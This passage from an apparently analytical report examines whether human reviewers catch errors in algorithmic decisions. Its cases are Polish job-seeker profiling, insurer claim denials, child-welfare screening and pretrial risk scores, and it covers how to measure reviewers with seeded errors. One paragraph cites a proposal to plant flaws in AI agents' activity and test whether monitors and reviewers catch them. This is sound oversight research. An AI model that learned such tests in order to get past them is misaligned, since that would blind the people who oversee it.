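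Advisers had independent information because they met the people they were profiling, and they had formal authority to change the profiles. Nearly half of them changed at least one profile, but together they changed only 0.58 percent of all profiles.

The software made changing a profile more work than accepting it. An adviser had to type a justification and saw a warning that the system recorded every change, which meant the ministry could check it. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that advisers mostly lacked time to consider the result in detail and feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per adviser. The average interview that December took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds per question, and a year later most took four minutes or less. The EDPS found that some local managers discouraged changes or banned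 them.

The ministry's training material also told advisers that they could change a profile if a job seeker's attitude did not seem to match their answers. Officials expected job seekers to lie to get more help, so they presented the override mainly as a defence against lying and gave advisers little reason to look for mistakes in the scoring.

The low override rate, like the 97 percent approval rate among Claude Code users, does not by itself prove that review failed, because nobody measured how many profiles were wrong. But in the government's evaluation, 80 percent of job centres wanted the system changed and 44 percent called it useless in daily work. Staff who thought so would probably have changed more than six profiles in 1,000 if doing so had been easy.

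The figure also misses much of what advisers did. They shaped many of the inputs by choosing the answers, and the software did not record that as an override. An auditor who counted overrides would conclude that the software made nearly every decision. The list of obstacles to finding work did not include homelessness, so some advisers entered "too much competition" for a homeless person, and others chose health problems or poor job-search skills. One approach was to make sure the person ended up in the third profile whatever the score. This discretion could help people or hurt them, and job seekers had no way to tell which, because the ministry advised staff to keep the questionnaire and the possible answers hidden. Some job seekers did not know that they had a profile.

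Job seekers had no formal right to appeal against a profile, and the challenges that led to the end of profiling came from outside the job centres. The digital rights group Panoptykon went to court to get the scoring rules published. The state audit office found that the system was ineffective and could discriminate, with single mothers, disabled people and rural residents more likely to get the third profile. In 2018, the Constitutional Court ruled that parliament, not the government, should have decided which data the system could use. The government then abolished the profiles.

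Sztandar-Sztanderska (2025), in *How Context Matters*, groups the influences on Polish advisers into policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. She argues that earlier research neglected these conditions and concentrated on the mental limits that make people over-rely on software. The Polish evidence supports her, because even an adviser with no automation bias would have had only five minutes, a warning on the screen and a manager who disliked changes.

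### Claim denials by US health insurers

American health insurers often refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to make that judgement. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), an investigation for the news organisation ProPublica, reported that Cigna's software compared each treatment with a list of diagnoses for which the company would accept it. If the patient's diagnosis was not on the list, the software passed the claim to a company doctor for denial. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

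That is about 100 hours of work. The same denials would have taken 40,000 hours at the eight minutes per case that Petrie's reviewer gets. The doctors were qualified and authorised to approve the claims and could have asked for patients' records, but former employees told the reporters that doctors signed denials in batches without opening the files. Cigna replied that the process used simple matching to speed up payment for routine procedures, and that nobody went without care because it took place after treatment. Patients could still get an unexpected bill.

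UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, faced complaints about nH Predict, software that its subsidiary naviHealth used to estimate how long an older patient would need to stay in a nursing home after leaving hospital. In *UnitedHealth pushed employees to follow an algorithm to cut off Medicare patients' rehab care*, Ross and Herman (2023) reported for the health news site STAT that managers told staff to keep stays within 1 percent of the predicted length. For a predicted stay of 20 days, that leaves less than five hours either way. An employee who knew that a patient still couldn't climb the stairs to her flat would miss the target by acting on that knowledge. UnitedHealth says the tool is a guide for planning care and does not determine coverage.

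Patients and their families sued both companies in 2023, and in 2025 federal judges let parts of both cases proceed without deciding whether the allegations were true. The plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case allege that more than 90 percent of appealed denials are reversed, and present this as the tool's error rate. They also allege that only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal. If 20 of 10,000 patients appeal and 18 win, the company wrongly denied at least 18 claims. The other 9,980 could include thousands of wrong denials or very few, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. The low appeal rate is more worrying than the reversal rate because it means that later review corrects almost none of the denials.

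Several states have responded by reserving denials for clinicians. Since January 2025, California has required a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make any decision to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers' software must consider the patient's own records and cannot rely only on data about groups. A Texas law from the same year bars automated systems from making such denials, even in part. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually, using independent medical judgement and without relying solely on anyone else's recommendation.

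A rule that only a doctor may deny a claim would have changed little at Cigna, where doctors already signed the denials. Arizona's requirement of individual review is more useful because signing a batch of denials plainly doesn't meet it. But these laws set no minimum review time, and to prove a violation, a regulator would need logs showing which records the doctor opened. The laws also don't change the insurer's financial interest in the decision.

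That interest is explicit in a pilot that Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people, started in January 2026 and planned to run for six years. Under the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, technology companies in six states use AI to help check whether certain treatments are necessary, including skin substitutes, nerve stimulators and knee surgery for arthritis. Software can help approve a request, but a licensed clinician has to decide on any refusal. Like the rule table for Petrie's office, this sets stricter requirements for adverse decisions than for favourable ones. However, the companies earn a share of the spending they prevent, so they gain when their clinicians refuse. Medicare adjusts the payments for quality and audits the companies' decisions, which may limit the damage. It would be simpler to pay the companies the same amount whatever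 their clinicians decide.

### Child-welfare screening in Allegheny County

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has used county records to score each report from 1 to 20, with higher scores for children more likely to be removed from home later. Screeners see the score alongside what the caller said and the family's history in the same records. They can decide against the score, but they need a supervisor's approval not to investigate the reports with the highest scores.

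The launch became a natural experiment because the live system miscalculated some of the inputs, so screeners saw some scores that were too high or too low. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later calculated the correct scores. Screeners' decisions had moved closer to the scores they saw after the launch, which shows that they were using the tool. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where ignoring it required a supervisor's approval.

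Screeners did not need to know about the fault to do this. If the tool missed a family's earlier investigations and gave the report a 6 instead of a 15, a screener who had just read about those investigations would have had a reason to act on them. Screeners also had the caller's account, which the faulty calculation did not affect.

Wrong scores still influenced some of the screeners' decisions. De-Arteaga and colleagues also judged the displayed scores against corrected ones, not against what happened to the children. A screener who moved towards the corrected score decided more as a working tool would have supported, which may or may not have been better for the child.

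A later study, *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022), analysed four years of decisions. If the county had acted on the scores alone, the share of reports investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, screeners said they considered the whole situation and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's limits. The 20-point gap is hypothetical because the tool never decided alone, and the smaller gap does not show that screeners chose the right families to investigate.

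That comparison suggests that the screeners helped, but another suggests that the tool did. In *Algorithms, Humans and Racial Disparities in Child Protective Systems*, Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan compared decisions made with and without the score. They found that the tool narrowed racial gaps in later stages of cases, including removals from home. Two of the three helped to develop the tool, so they had an interest in the result. Both findings can be true, since screeners and tool together could produce smaller gaps than either would alone. But the studies measured different decisions, and neither randomly assigned who saw a score.

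### The randomised trial in Larimer County

*The Impact of Algorithmic Tools on Child Protection* (Grimon and Mills, 2022) describes a randomised trial in Larimer County, Colorado, whose screeners helped to design the Sibyl explanation screens. Teams of social workers saw an algorithmic tool's score for only some reports, chosen at random. For every report, they had the caller's allegations and the family's records, and they discussed the case for several minutes. They were free to ignore the score.

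Grimon and Mills tracked the children afterwards through hospital records. Those whose screening team had access to the score were about 30 percent less likely to go to hospital with an injury, and racial disparities in contact with child protection services also narrowed. This evidence is unusually direct because the trial measured harm to children, while most of the experiments described earlier measured whether people gave the right answer.

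The tool did not lead the teams to investigate more of the children it rated as high-risk, so they did not achieve this result simply by following the score. Notes of their discussions suggest that they paid more attention to the details of the new allegation because the score already summarised the family's history. If so, the score helped because the software processed hundreds of historical inputs, leaving the teams to consider the facts it did not have. This explanation is plausible, but the trial can't confirm it because it did not randomise how teams discussed cases. Hospital stays for injuries are also rare, so the size of the effect is uncertain, and the trial took place in only one county.

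Both groups in Larimer's trial had a team of reviewers, so the trial measured what the score added to human judgement. It did not test how the county would have done if the score alone had decided.

### A pretrial risk score in Wisconsin

A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, allows a comparison of decisions made by a person alone, a person with a score, and the score alone. After an arrest, a judge decides whether to release the defendant on a signed promise to return to court or to demand cash bail, which keeps some people in jail because they can't pay. The Public Safety Assessment uses nine facts about the defendant's age and criminal record to estimate the risk that they will miss court or commit another crime, and the county turns these scores into a recommendation. The judge received the scores and recommendation in some cases but not others, depending on the case number. In every case,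 the judge read the police account of the arrest and could hear from the lawyers.

*Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023), a first analysis of 1,891 cases, found that providing the assessment had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour. There were hints that it made decisions more lenient for women and harsher for men rated as risky.

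Measuring whether the decisions became more accurate is difficult because nobody can observe what a person given cash bail would have done if released without it. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the random assignment to get around this. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants:

| | Judge alone | Judge with the score |
|---|---|---|
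| Released without cash bail, new offence | 100 | 90 |
| Released without cash bail, no new offence | 600 | 580 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 330 |

Because assignment was random, both groups should contain about the same number of people who would commit an offence if released. With these invented figures, ten fewer of them were released in the second group, so judges with the score must have imposed cash bail on ten more. By the same reasoning, they also imposed it on 20 more people who would not have offended. Nobody can tell which of the 330 defendants these were, but the totals are enough to compare the two ways of deciding. The score helped if, and only if, wrongly releasing someone is more than twice as bad as wrongly demanding cash.

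In the real data, the recommendations did not make judges' decisions more accurate. Judges, with or without the score, were more accurate than the score alone or a large language model would have been. This is good evidence for keeping the judge, but it gives little reason to buy the score. The judges probably did better because they knew what had happened in the current case, which a score based on age and past record covers poorly. The result is weaker evidence about newer or better models, and accuracy here means predicting misconduct, which is only part of a fair bail decision.

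### Do information, time and authority explain the difference?

One explanation for these results is that reviewers succeed when they have information the software lacks, enough time to use it, and real authority to decide differently.

| Programme | Information beyond the output | Time | Authority to change the result | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, online phase | None, as nobody usually looked | None | Not used before the notice went out | Unlawful debts |
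| Polish profiling | A short interview | About 5 minutes | Formal, but recorded and discouraged | 0.58% of profiles changed |
| Cigna's denials | Patient records, reportedly unopened | 1.2 seconds | Formal | More than 300,000 denials in two months |
| Allegheny | The call and family records | Enough to consult both | Yes, with a supervisor for the highest scores | Some wrong scores resisted |
| Larimer | Allegations and family records | Several minutes, in a team | Yes | Fewer injuries with the tool |
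| Dane County | Police account and lawyers' arguments | A court hearing | Yes | No gain from the score, but judges beat it |

At least one condition was plainly missing in each of the three failures, while the reviewers in the other three cases had all of them to a reasonable degree. The MASAI trial also fits this pattern, since its radiologists could examine every mammogram themselves and rejected many of the software's warnings. Authority alone wasn't enough, because Cigna's doctors had it, as did the hiring managers in the ICO's study who clicked "reject" on candidates they had only glanced at.

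Authority and time seem to help only if the reviewer can find out what the software got wrong or left out. Polish advisers with 30 minutes per interview might have recorded better answers, but staff in the manual version of Robodebt could have spent all day on the averaged figures without discovering that a debt did not exist. For Petrie's office, obtaining payslips should therefore come before lengthening reviews.

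Dane County shows that meeting the conditions does not guarantee that a tool is worth having. Well-informed judges protected defendants from a weak score, but defendants would have been just as well off if the county had never bought the tool. The Larimer tool was more useful, perhaps because it condensed records that a team could not have read in a few minutes, whereas a judge can read a criminal record without help.

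Financial incentives are a competing explanation. Robodebt was a savings measure, Cigna and UnitedHealth kept whatever they did not pay out, and the Polish profiles rationed scarce help. The people who ran these programmes therefore had a reason to want few overrides, and so to give reviewers little time or information. In a child-welfare office, by contrast, investigating too little can leave a child in danger and investigating too much overwhelms the staff, so the office has reason to avoid both. On this account, poor working conditions for reviewers are mostly a symptom, and if a law required ten minutes per case, an organisation that wanted few overrides would find another way to discourage them. The two explanations can't be distinguished using these six programmes, because the organisations that stood to save money were also the ones whose reviewers lacked time or information.

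The comparison has other weaknesses. Robodebt, Poland and the insurers are well known because they went wrong, while quieter failures and uneventful successes leave few records. The kind of evidence also differs, since journalists, courts and inquiries documented the failures, while researchers working with the agencies studied the three successful or mixed cases. Counties that agree to a randomised trial may be unusually careful. The measures of success range from overrides to hospital stays, and a programme could do well on one and badly on another. No study of the three successful or mixed cases randomly varied a reviewer's time, information or authority. The trials in Larimer and Dane County varied only whether people saw a score, so the evidence for those three conditions comes from comparing very different programmes and from experiments in which people weren't making real decisions.

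## How can an organisation tell whether its reviewers catch errors?

An organisation can easily track how often reviewers override the system, and the EDPS checklist includes this rate among its indicators. But in Poland's job centres the rate was a poor measure of review quality, because nobody knew how many profiles were wrong.

Suppose the larger benefits office buys a better model, so that only 2 percent of the 3,900 cases its reviewers check each month are wrong. That is 78 wrong outputs and 3,822 right ones. If the reviewers catch 60 percent of the wrong ones and overturn 5 percent of the right ones, they make 47 correct overrides and 191 mistaken ones. Their override rate of 6 percent looks like healthy scepticism, but four out of five overrides are mistakes, because there are 49 right outputs for every wrong one. Two very different teams could produce the same total of 238 overrides:

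| | These reviewers | Reviewers who override at random | Better reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught, out of 78 | 47 | 5 | 70 |
| Right outputs overturned, out of 3,822 | 191 | 233 | 168 |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 31 | 73 | 8 |
| Override rate | 6.1% | 6.1% | 6.1% |

The first team does more good than harm only if the errors it catches are on average at least four times as bad as the errors it adds.

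The office can find the 191 mistaken overrides by rechecking all 238 overrides. The 31 errors that reviewers accepted are harder to find because they are spread among 3,662 accepted cases. If the office rechecked 200 of those cases at random, it would find one or two of the errors.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people spot faint or rare signals, describes a reviewer with two numbers. Sensitivity is how well the reviewer can tell wrong outputs from right ones. The criterion is how much evidence they need before they object. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

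Let H be the share of wrong outputs he catches and F the share of right outputs he overturns. The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50 percent becomes 0, 60 percent becomes 0.25 and 5 percent becomes −1.64. For the first team:

- Sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.25 + 1.64 ≈ 1.9
- Criterion: c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)] = −½ × (0.25 − 1.64) ≈ 0.7

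A sensitivity of 0 means the reviewer can't tell wrong outputs from right ones, as with the team that overrides at random. The better team's sensitivity is about 3. A reviewer with a positive criterion is reluctant to object, and one with a negative criterion objects readily.

The formulas fail if a reviewer catches every error, because z(100%) is infinite. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes a standard correction, which adds a half to the number of catches and one to the number of errors. Someone who caught five out of five errors would then have a rate of 5.5/6, or 92 percent.

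Suppose a manager tells the first team to be more suspicious. If their criterion falls to 0.3 and their sensitivity stays the same, they will catch 58 wrong outputs instead of 47 but overturn 404 right ones instead of 191. If training instead raises their sensitivity to 2.5 and their criterion stays at its original level, they will catch 55 wrong outputs and overturn 99 right ones. A manager who counts only caught errors would prefer the more suspicious team to the better trained one.

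Training can easily make people more sceptical without making them better at spotting errors. *Re-examining the bad news game* (Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2025) describes a re-analysis of studies of an online game meant to help people recognise misinformation. In all but two cases, the game made players more sceptical of news in general but no better at telling true headlines from false ones. One of the exceptions was a study in India. Seabrooke and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 150 Indian participants, varying which headlines came before and after the game, and found no clear change in scepticism or in the ability to tell true headlines from false ones.

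The AI Act's provision on automation bias could have a similar effect. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, warn that providers may do no more than tell overseers that the bias exists. They also argue that the Act gives providers a reason to design systems that encourage people to correct too much rather than too little.

Some warnings work better. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026), 175 students classified images of tissue with help from a simulated AI that always got one kind of sample wrong. Students who had read that 20 percent of the AI's recommendations were wrong made errors on 13 percent of the samples it got wrong, compared with 29 percent for students who had not. The warning made no visible difference when the AI was right. But the task was easy and the AI's mistake was always the same, so students could learn to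 spot it. In a later experiment, students who had AI help and a warning still made more errors than students without AI.

Some evidence also suggests that training can raise sensitivity. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* taught novices to recognise 14 categories of harmless items instead of weapons. A benefits office could similarly show reviewers many files in which a claimant really had two jobs. Before choosing the training, the office needs to know why its reviewers miss errors. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the relevant information, whether they notice it and whether they interpret it correctly. In Joan Petrie's case, the payslip could be missing from the file, unopened or misread, and training can fix only the last two problems.

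### Planting known errors

An organisation can measure how many errors its reviewers catch by placing known wrong outputs, called seeded errors, among real cases. If it plants 200 in a month and reviewers catch 120, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a margin of error of 7 percentage points. At eight minutes a case, reviewing the seeded errors takes about 27 hours, or about 5 percent of the reviewers' time.

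The result is much less precise for individuals. Each of the four reviewers sees only 50 seeded errors, so someone who catches 30 could have a true rate between 45 and 74 percent. *Using Threat Image Projection Data For Assessing Individual Screener Performance*, a paper about airport staff, recommends pooling data to get a large enough sample before judging anyone.

A test that counts only the errors reviewers catch rewards suspicion, since a reviewer who overturned every recommendation would score 100 percent. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* recommends placing true but surprising statements beside the errors. The office could plant correct recommendations that look odd, such as stopping payments to someone whose wages really doubled in a month.

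Seeding can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. The 200 planted errors raise the share of wrong outputs from 2 percent to almost 7 percent, and people object more readily when errors are common. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from experiments in which people searched images for a target. When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one (a difference of 1.8 standard deviations), but their ability to tell whether a target was present did not change significantly. Smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, so the true effect may be weaker. The office's reviewers may still catch a smaller share of errors in ordinary months than in a month with seeding.

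Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, tried to use this effect as a remedy. Volunteers searched images for blurred ovals that stood for tumours. In one condition, planted targets raised the share of images containing an oval from 4 to 44 percent. Compared with having two people read every image, this increased both hits and false alarms but left sensitivity, the ability to tell images with targets from those without, about the same. Chen and Howe therefore advised against trying it in a clinic. The evidence better supports using seeded errors to measure reviewers than to improve them.

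### False weapons in real luggage

Airport baggage screening is the best-known example of seeded errors in real work. Threat image projection adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag, and records whether the screener notices it. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of these images, and that earlier studies found rates of about 80 to 90 percent. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to get more training and pass a test before they resume screening.

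The same data can show when reviewers start to miss errors. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a research newsletter, describes a study in which screeners' detection rate fell by 2 percent after ten minutes under a high workload, then declined faster as the shift went on. Before setting a maximum workload, a benefits office could compare its reviewers' catch rates early and late in the day.

Screeners recognise some of the projected images as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of them. About a third had a visible flaw, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through a shoe, or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65 percent of images with loose items in a tray but 8 percent of those with a bag. Even if screeners caught every flawed image, they must have caught about 82 percent of the others to reach 88 percent overall.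 The flaws therefore can't explain most of the score.

A good score still doesn't prove that screeners would catch a real weapon. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of up to 95 percent among baggage screeners. That figure comes from a different source and may reflect different conditions, but the gap is large enough to justify testing with more than one method. For a benefits office, the most realistic planted errors are probably copies of its own past mistakes, such as Petrie's phantom second job.

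AI companies seem further behind. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review what automatic monitors flag in AI agents' work. It proposes planting flaws throughout the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitors and the reviewers.

### Second reviews and audits

Seeded errors test only whether reviewers catch mistakes that someone thought to plant. A blind second review of a sample of real cases can reveal errors that nobody anticipated when the two reviewers disagree, but not errors that both miss.

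The office can also use the number of errors two reviewers both caught to estimate how many they both missed. Suppose each catches 47 of the 78 errors. If they work independently, they will have about 28 in common, and the office can estimate the total as 47 × 47 / 28, or about 79. But if both overlook the same kind of problem, they might have 40 in common. The estimate then falls to 55, and the office would believe that both reviewers had missed only one error when they had both missed 24. Chen and Howe cite research showing that when one person misses a rare target in an image, a second person tends to miss it too.

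The EDPS checklist also recommends periodically testing staff without the system's output, which can show how the output affects them. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme. Those who saw an AI recommendation needed less evidence to say the theme was present than those who worked alone, although the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or sensitivity. People who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no significant shift. Comparing only accuracy would have missed this change, which affects who bears the errors. Tests without the output don't show how many wrong outputs reviewers accept in their ordinary work, so an office needs both kinds of test.

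None of these checks covers the 6,100 claims a month that the model settles alone. Suppose a random audit of 200 of them finds one error, which suggests about 30 among all 6,100. The reviewers' 47 catches would then be 43 percent of all the model's errors, not 60 percent. A sample this small gives only a rough estimate. The EDPS gives 10 percent as an example of a sampling rate for logs, and recommends including both favourable and adverse outcomes.

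Appeals bring in new evidence, but only on the cases that people appeal. A fall in appeals could mean that there were fewer errors or that the decision letters became more confusing. To find out which, the office could contact a random sample of people who did not appeal and ask for the documents that would settle their cases.

### When the outcome never appears

The most direct test is to compare reviewers' decisions with what later happens. A bank that approves a loan learns within a few years whether the customer repays it. If it refuses the loan, it never learns whether the customer would have repaid, so it cannot see when a reviewer has wrongly upheld a refusal. Checking only approved loans would make a very strict reviewer look excellent, because few of the customers they approve default.

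Benefits decisions are different because the facts usually don't depend on the decision. After the office stops Petrie's payment, it can still find out whether she had two jobs in April. Refusing a loan, a job or bail prevents the event that would show whether the refusal was right.

One remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Suppose a bank lends to 50 of 1,000 people it would otherwise have refused, and 35 repay. That suggests that about 70 percent of the group would have repaid, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 55 to 82 percent. The bank loses money on the 15 loans that default, and a loan that someone can't repay harms the borrower too, so the bank should limit the experiment to small loans.

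Randomly assigning cases to reviewers can provide similar information without extra approvals. Suppose two loan officers each get 1,000 randomly assigned applicants. The strict officer approves 600, of whom 30 default, and the lenient one approves 700, of whom 45 default. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, her 100 additional customers account for about 15 defaults, so about 85 percent of them repay. This method cannot estimate how many of the applicants whom both officers would refuse would have repaid.

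Even complete outcome data can mislead. An applicant may default because she lost her job a year after a sensible approval. A reviewer's record over hundreds of cases is therefore more informative than any one result.

### Testing on live cases

A seeded error can harm someone if it takes effect. The office should use invented claimants or altered copies of closed files with the names removed, and the payment software should block any order based on them. The office should not alter a real claimant's recommendation to test the reviewer, and in medicine, hiding a correct warning about a tumour for the same purpose would be even more clearly wrong.

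The EDPS checklist supports planting anomalies regularly only where the test does not harm reviewers' performance or affect individuals. This condition is hard to meet because 27 hours spent on invented claims reduce the time available for real ones. The office can meet it by adding staff time for the test instead of cutting the time per case.

Reviewers should know that the office plants errors, but not which cases contain them. Chen and Howe told their volunteers about the planted targets because they thought a clinic could not deceive its radiologists. Telling people may make them more careful than usual, but secret tests could damage the trust that staff need to report their own mistakes. If an audit of real cases finds that the office wrongly stopped someone's payment, the office has to repay her as well as record the error.

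### Should the law require a test?

While the AI Act was still a draft, an article in The Parliament Magazine proposed that it require randomised trials of human oversight. The trials would be part of the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. Under the proposal, if a trial showed that people could not prevent a system's biases, nobody should deploy it in that form. The article cites an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation and several rounds of practice.

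The final Act requires providers to make oversight possible but does not require such a trial. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways of checking compliance. An assessor with a checklist can quickly confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have had training, but all three teams in the table above could pass this check. Experiments measure what reviewers catch, but they take time and expertise, and the results may not apply to another workplace. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, for example by running an experiment when the checklist gives no clear answer.

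The strongest practical objection to the proposal is that a provider tests its product before sale, usually with people who will never work in Petrie's office, and can't foresee the office's quotas or missing payslips. It would make more sense to require providers to test the design and deployers to test their own staff. The deployer's test need not take much staff time, since reviewing 200 seeded errors takes 27 hours, though someone also has to write them. Legislators would still have to choose a pass mark. If it counted only caught errors, it would encourage the excessive correction that Laux and Ruschemeier warn about.

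### What an auditor should ask to see

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists checks that assessors can make under Article 14, such as whether operators can intervene and whether logs record the system's actions and decisions. Those checks establish that review is possible. To find out whether it works, an auditor should also ask for:

- the number of wrong outputs caught and missed, and of right outputs accepted and overturned, with an explanation of how the office knows which were wrong;
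- the seeded cases themselves, including the correct ones, and the results for each type of error;
- the results of random checks on accepted outputs and on cases that no person reviewed;
- the logs for a few cases that the auditor picks, showing which documents the reviewer opened before deciding;
- the time from the model's output to the review, and from the review to the correction;
- a list of what the office changed after its last test.

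The auditor should also watch a reviewer override an output on the live system, using an invented claim, and check that the payment software applies the reviewer's decision.

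## If the model is more accurate, why keep the reviewer?

A careful test of reviewers can show that an office would make fewer mistakes without them. The larger office's improved model gets 78 of 3,900 cases wrong, but 222 are wrong after human review, because the reviewers overturn so many correct outputs. Claimants would be better off without human review unless the errors reviewers catch are much worse than the ones they add.

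### What the pooled experiments found

Research on people working with AI often finds the same thing. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first analysis.

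Both analyses report Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. This lets researchers combine results from tests that use different scales. If reviewers average 80 percent correct with a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| People with AI compared with | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
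|---|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

People did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. That average, −0.35, comes from only 171 of the 1,955 results in the newer analysis, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. Those that did may be unusual. Results also varied so much between experiments that the average is a poor forecast for any one office.

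In the 2024 analysis, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI (+0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate (−0.54). In one experiment, people used an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. On bird photographs, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. On fake hotel reviews, they were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

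Some researchers think these averages understate how well people work with AI in real jobs. Berger and colleagues point out that the typical experiment in the 2024 analysis was a single session of about 30 cases, with no practice or feedback. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a more accurate AI when they had useful signals about its accuracy. That would reduce the loss, but someone who only learns to agree with the AI can't improve on it.

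Riedl and Weidmann (2026), in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, found larger benefits when people could converse with the model. They analysed data on 667 people who answered questions on maths, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while talking to a language model. People got 55.5 percent right alone, and even a weak model that scored 39 percent alone raised their accuracy by about 16 points. But when Riedl and Weidmann applied the same method to Bansal and colleagues' experiments, in which people received fixed advice, people with AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A reviewer who gets a score and a recommendation is similarly limited to fixed advice. Being able to question the model might help, though benefit files, unlike exam questions, often lack some of the information needed to reach an answer.

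The 2026 analysis also found that when people and AI handled different parts of a task, the combination showed larger gains over people alone and over whichever of the two did better alone. Gains over people alone were also larger when the AI's output came with explanations. Both findings are correlations and don't establish a cause. Researchers may divide the work mainly in tasks that are easy to split, and those tasks might suit a combination of people and AI anyway. Explanations may have only made people agree more often with a more accurate AI, as Bansal and colleagues suspected of earlier experiments. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory and want controlled experiments to test them.

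### The condition for beating both

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out when a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. Suppose the final decision never departs from an answer on which the two agree. Only disagreements can then separate the pair from the AI. Each time the person rightly sticks to their own answer, the pair gains a case on the AI, and each time they wrongly do so, it loses one:

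pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = share of right overrides − share of wrong overrides

If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, the two together are more accurate than either alone exactly when the reviewer's correct overrides outnumber the wrong ones. If the reviewer is more accurate, the model's output has to prevent more of the reviewer's mistakes than it causes.

The researchers checked this against seven sets of clinical data. In each, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer (simulated in some studies) and then made a final decision.

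| Task | Doctors alone | AI alone | Together | Doctor kept own answer against the AI, rightly | Wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee scans | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 | 238 |
| Heart traces | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 | 102 |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 | 649 |
| Inflamed bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 | 350 |
| Severity of colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 | 345 |
| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 | 251 |
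| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 | 9 |

In the last three studies, doctors working with the AI were more accurate than either doctors or the AI alone, and their correct overrides outnumbered their incorrect ones. These were also the studies in which doctors alone were slightly more accurate than the AI.

Campagner and colleagues attribute the four failures to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. But by their own counts, doctors in those studies who were right when the AI was wrong kept their answer about 85 to 91 percent of the time, so they were still resisting it. Doctors who were wrong when the AI was right also kept their answer 59 to 84 percent of the time. This fits better with the possibility that the doctors anchored on their own diagnosis, like the veterinary radiologists who gave a provisional answer first.

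The condition also shows what happens to a reviewer when the model improves. If q is the share of outputs that are wrong, and he overturns a share H of the wrong ones and F of the right ones, he reduces the number of errors only if

q·H > (1 − q)·F

Joan Petrie's reviewer catches 75 percent of wrong flags and overturns 10 percent of right ones, so he corrects more errors than he adds as long as more than about 12 percent of flags are wrong. A third are wrong now. If a new model reduced that share to one in ten, he would add more errors than he corrected, even if he reviewed flags as well as he does now.

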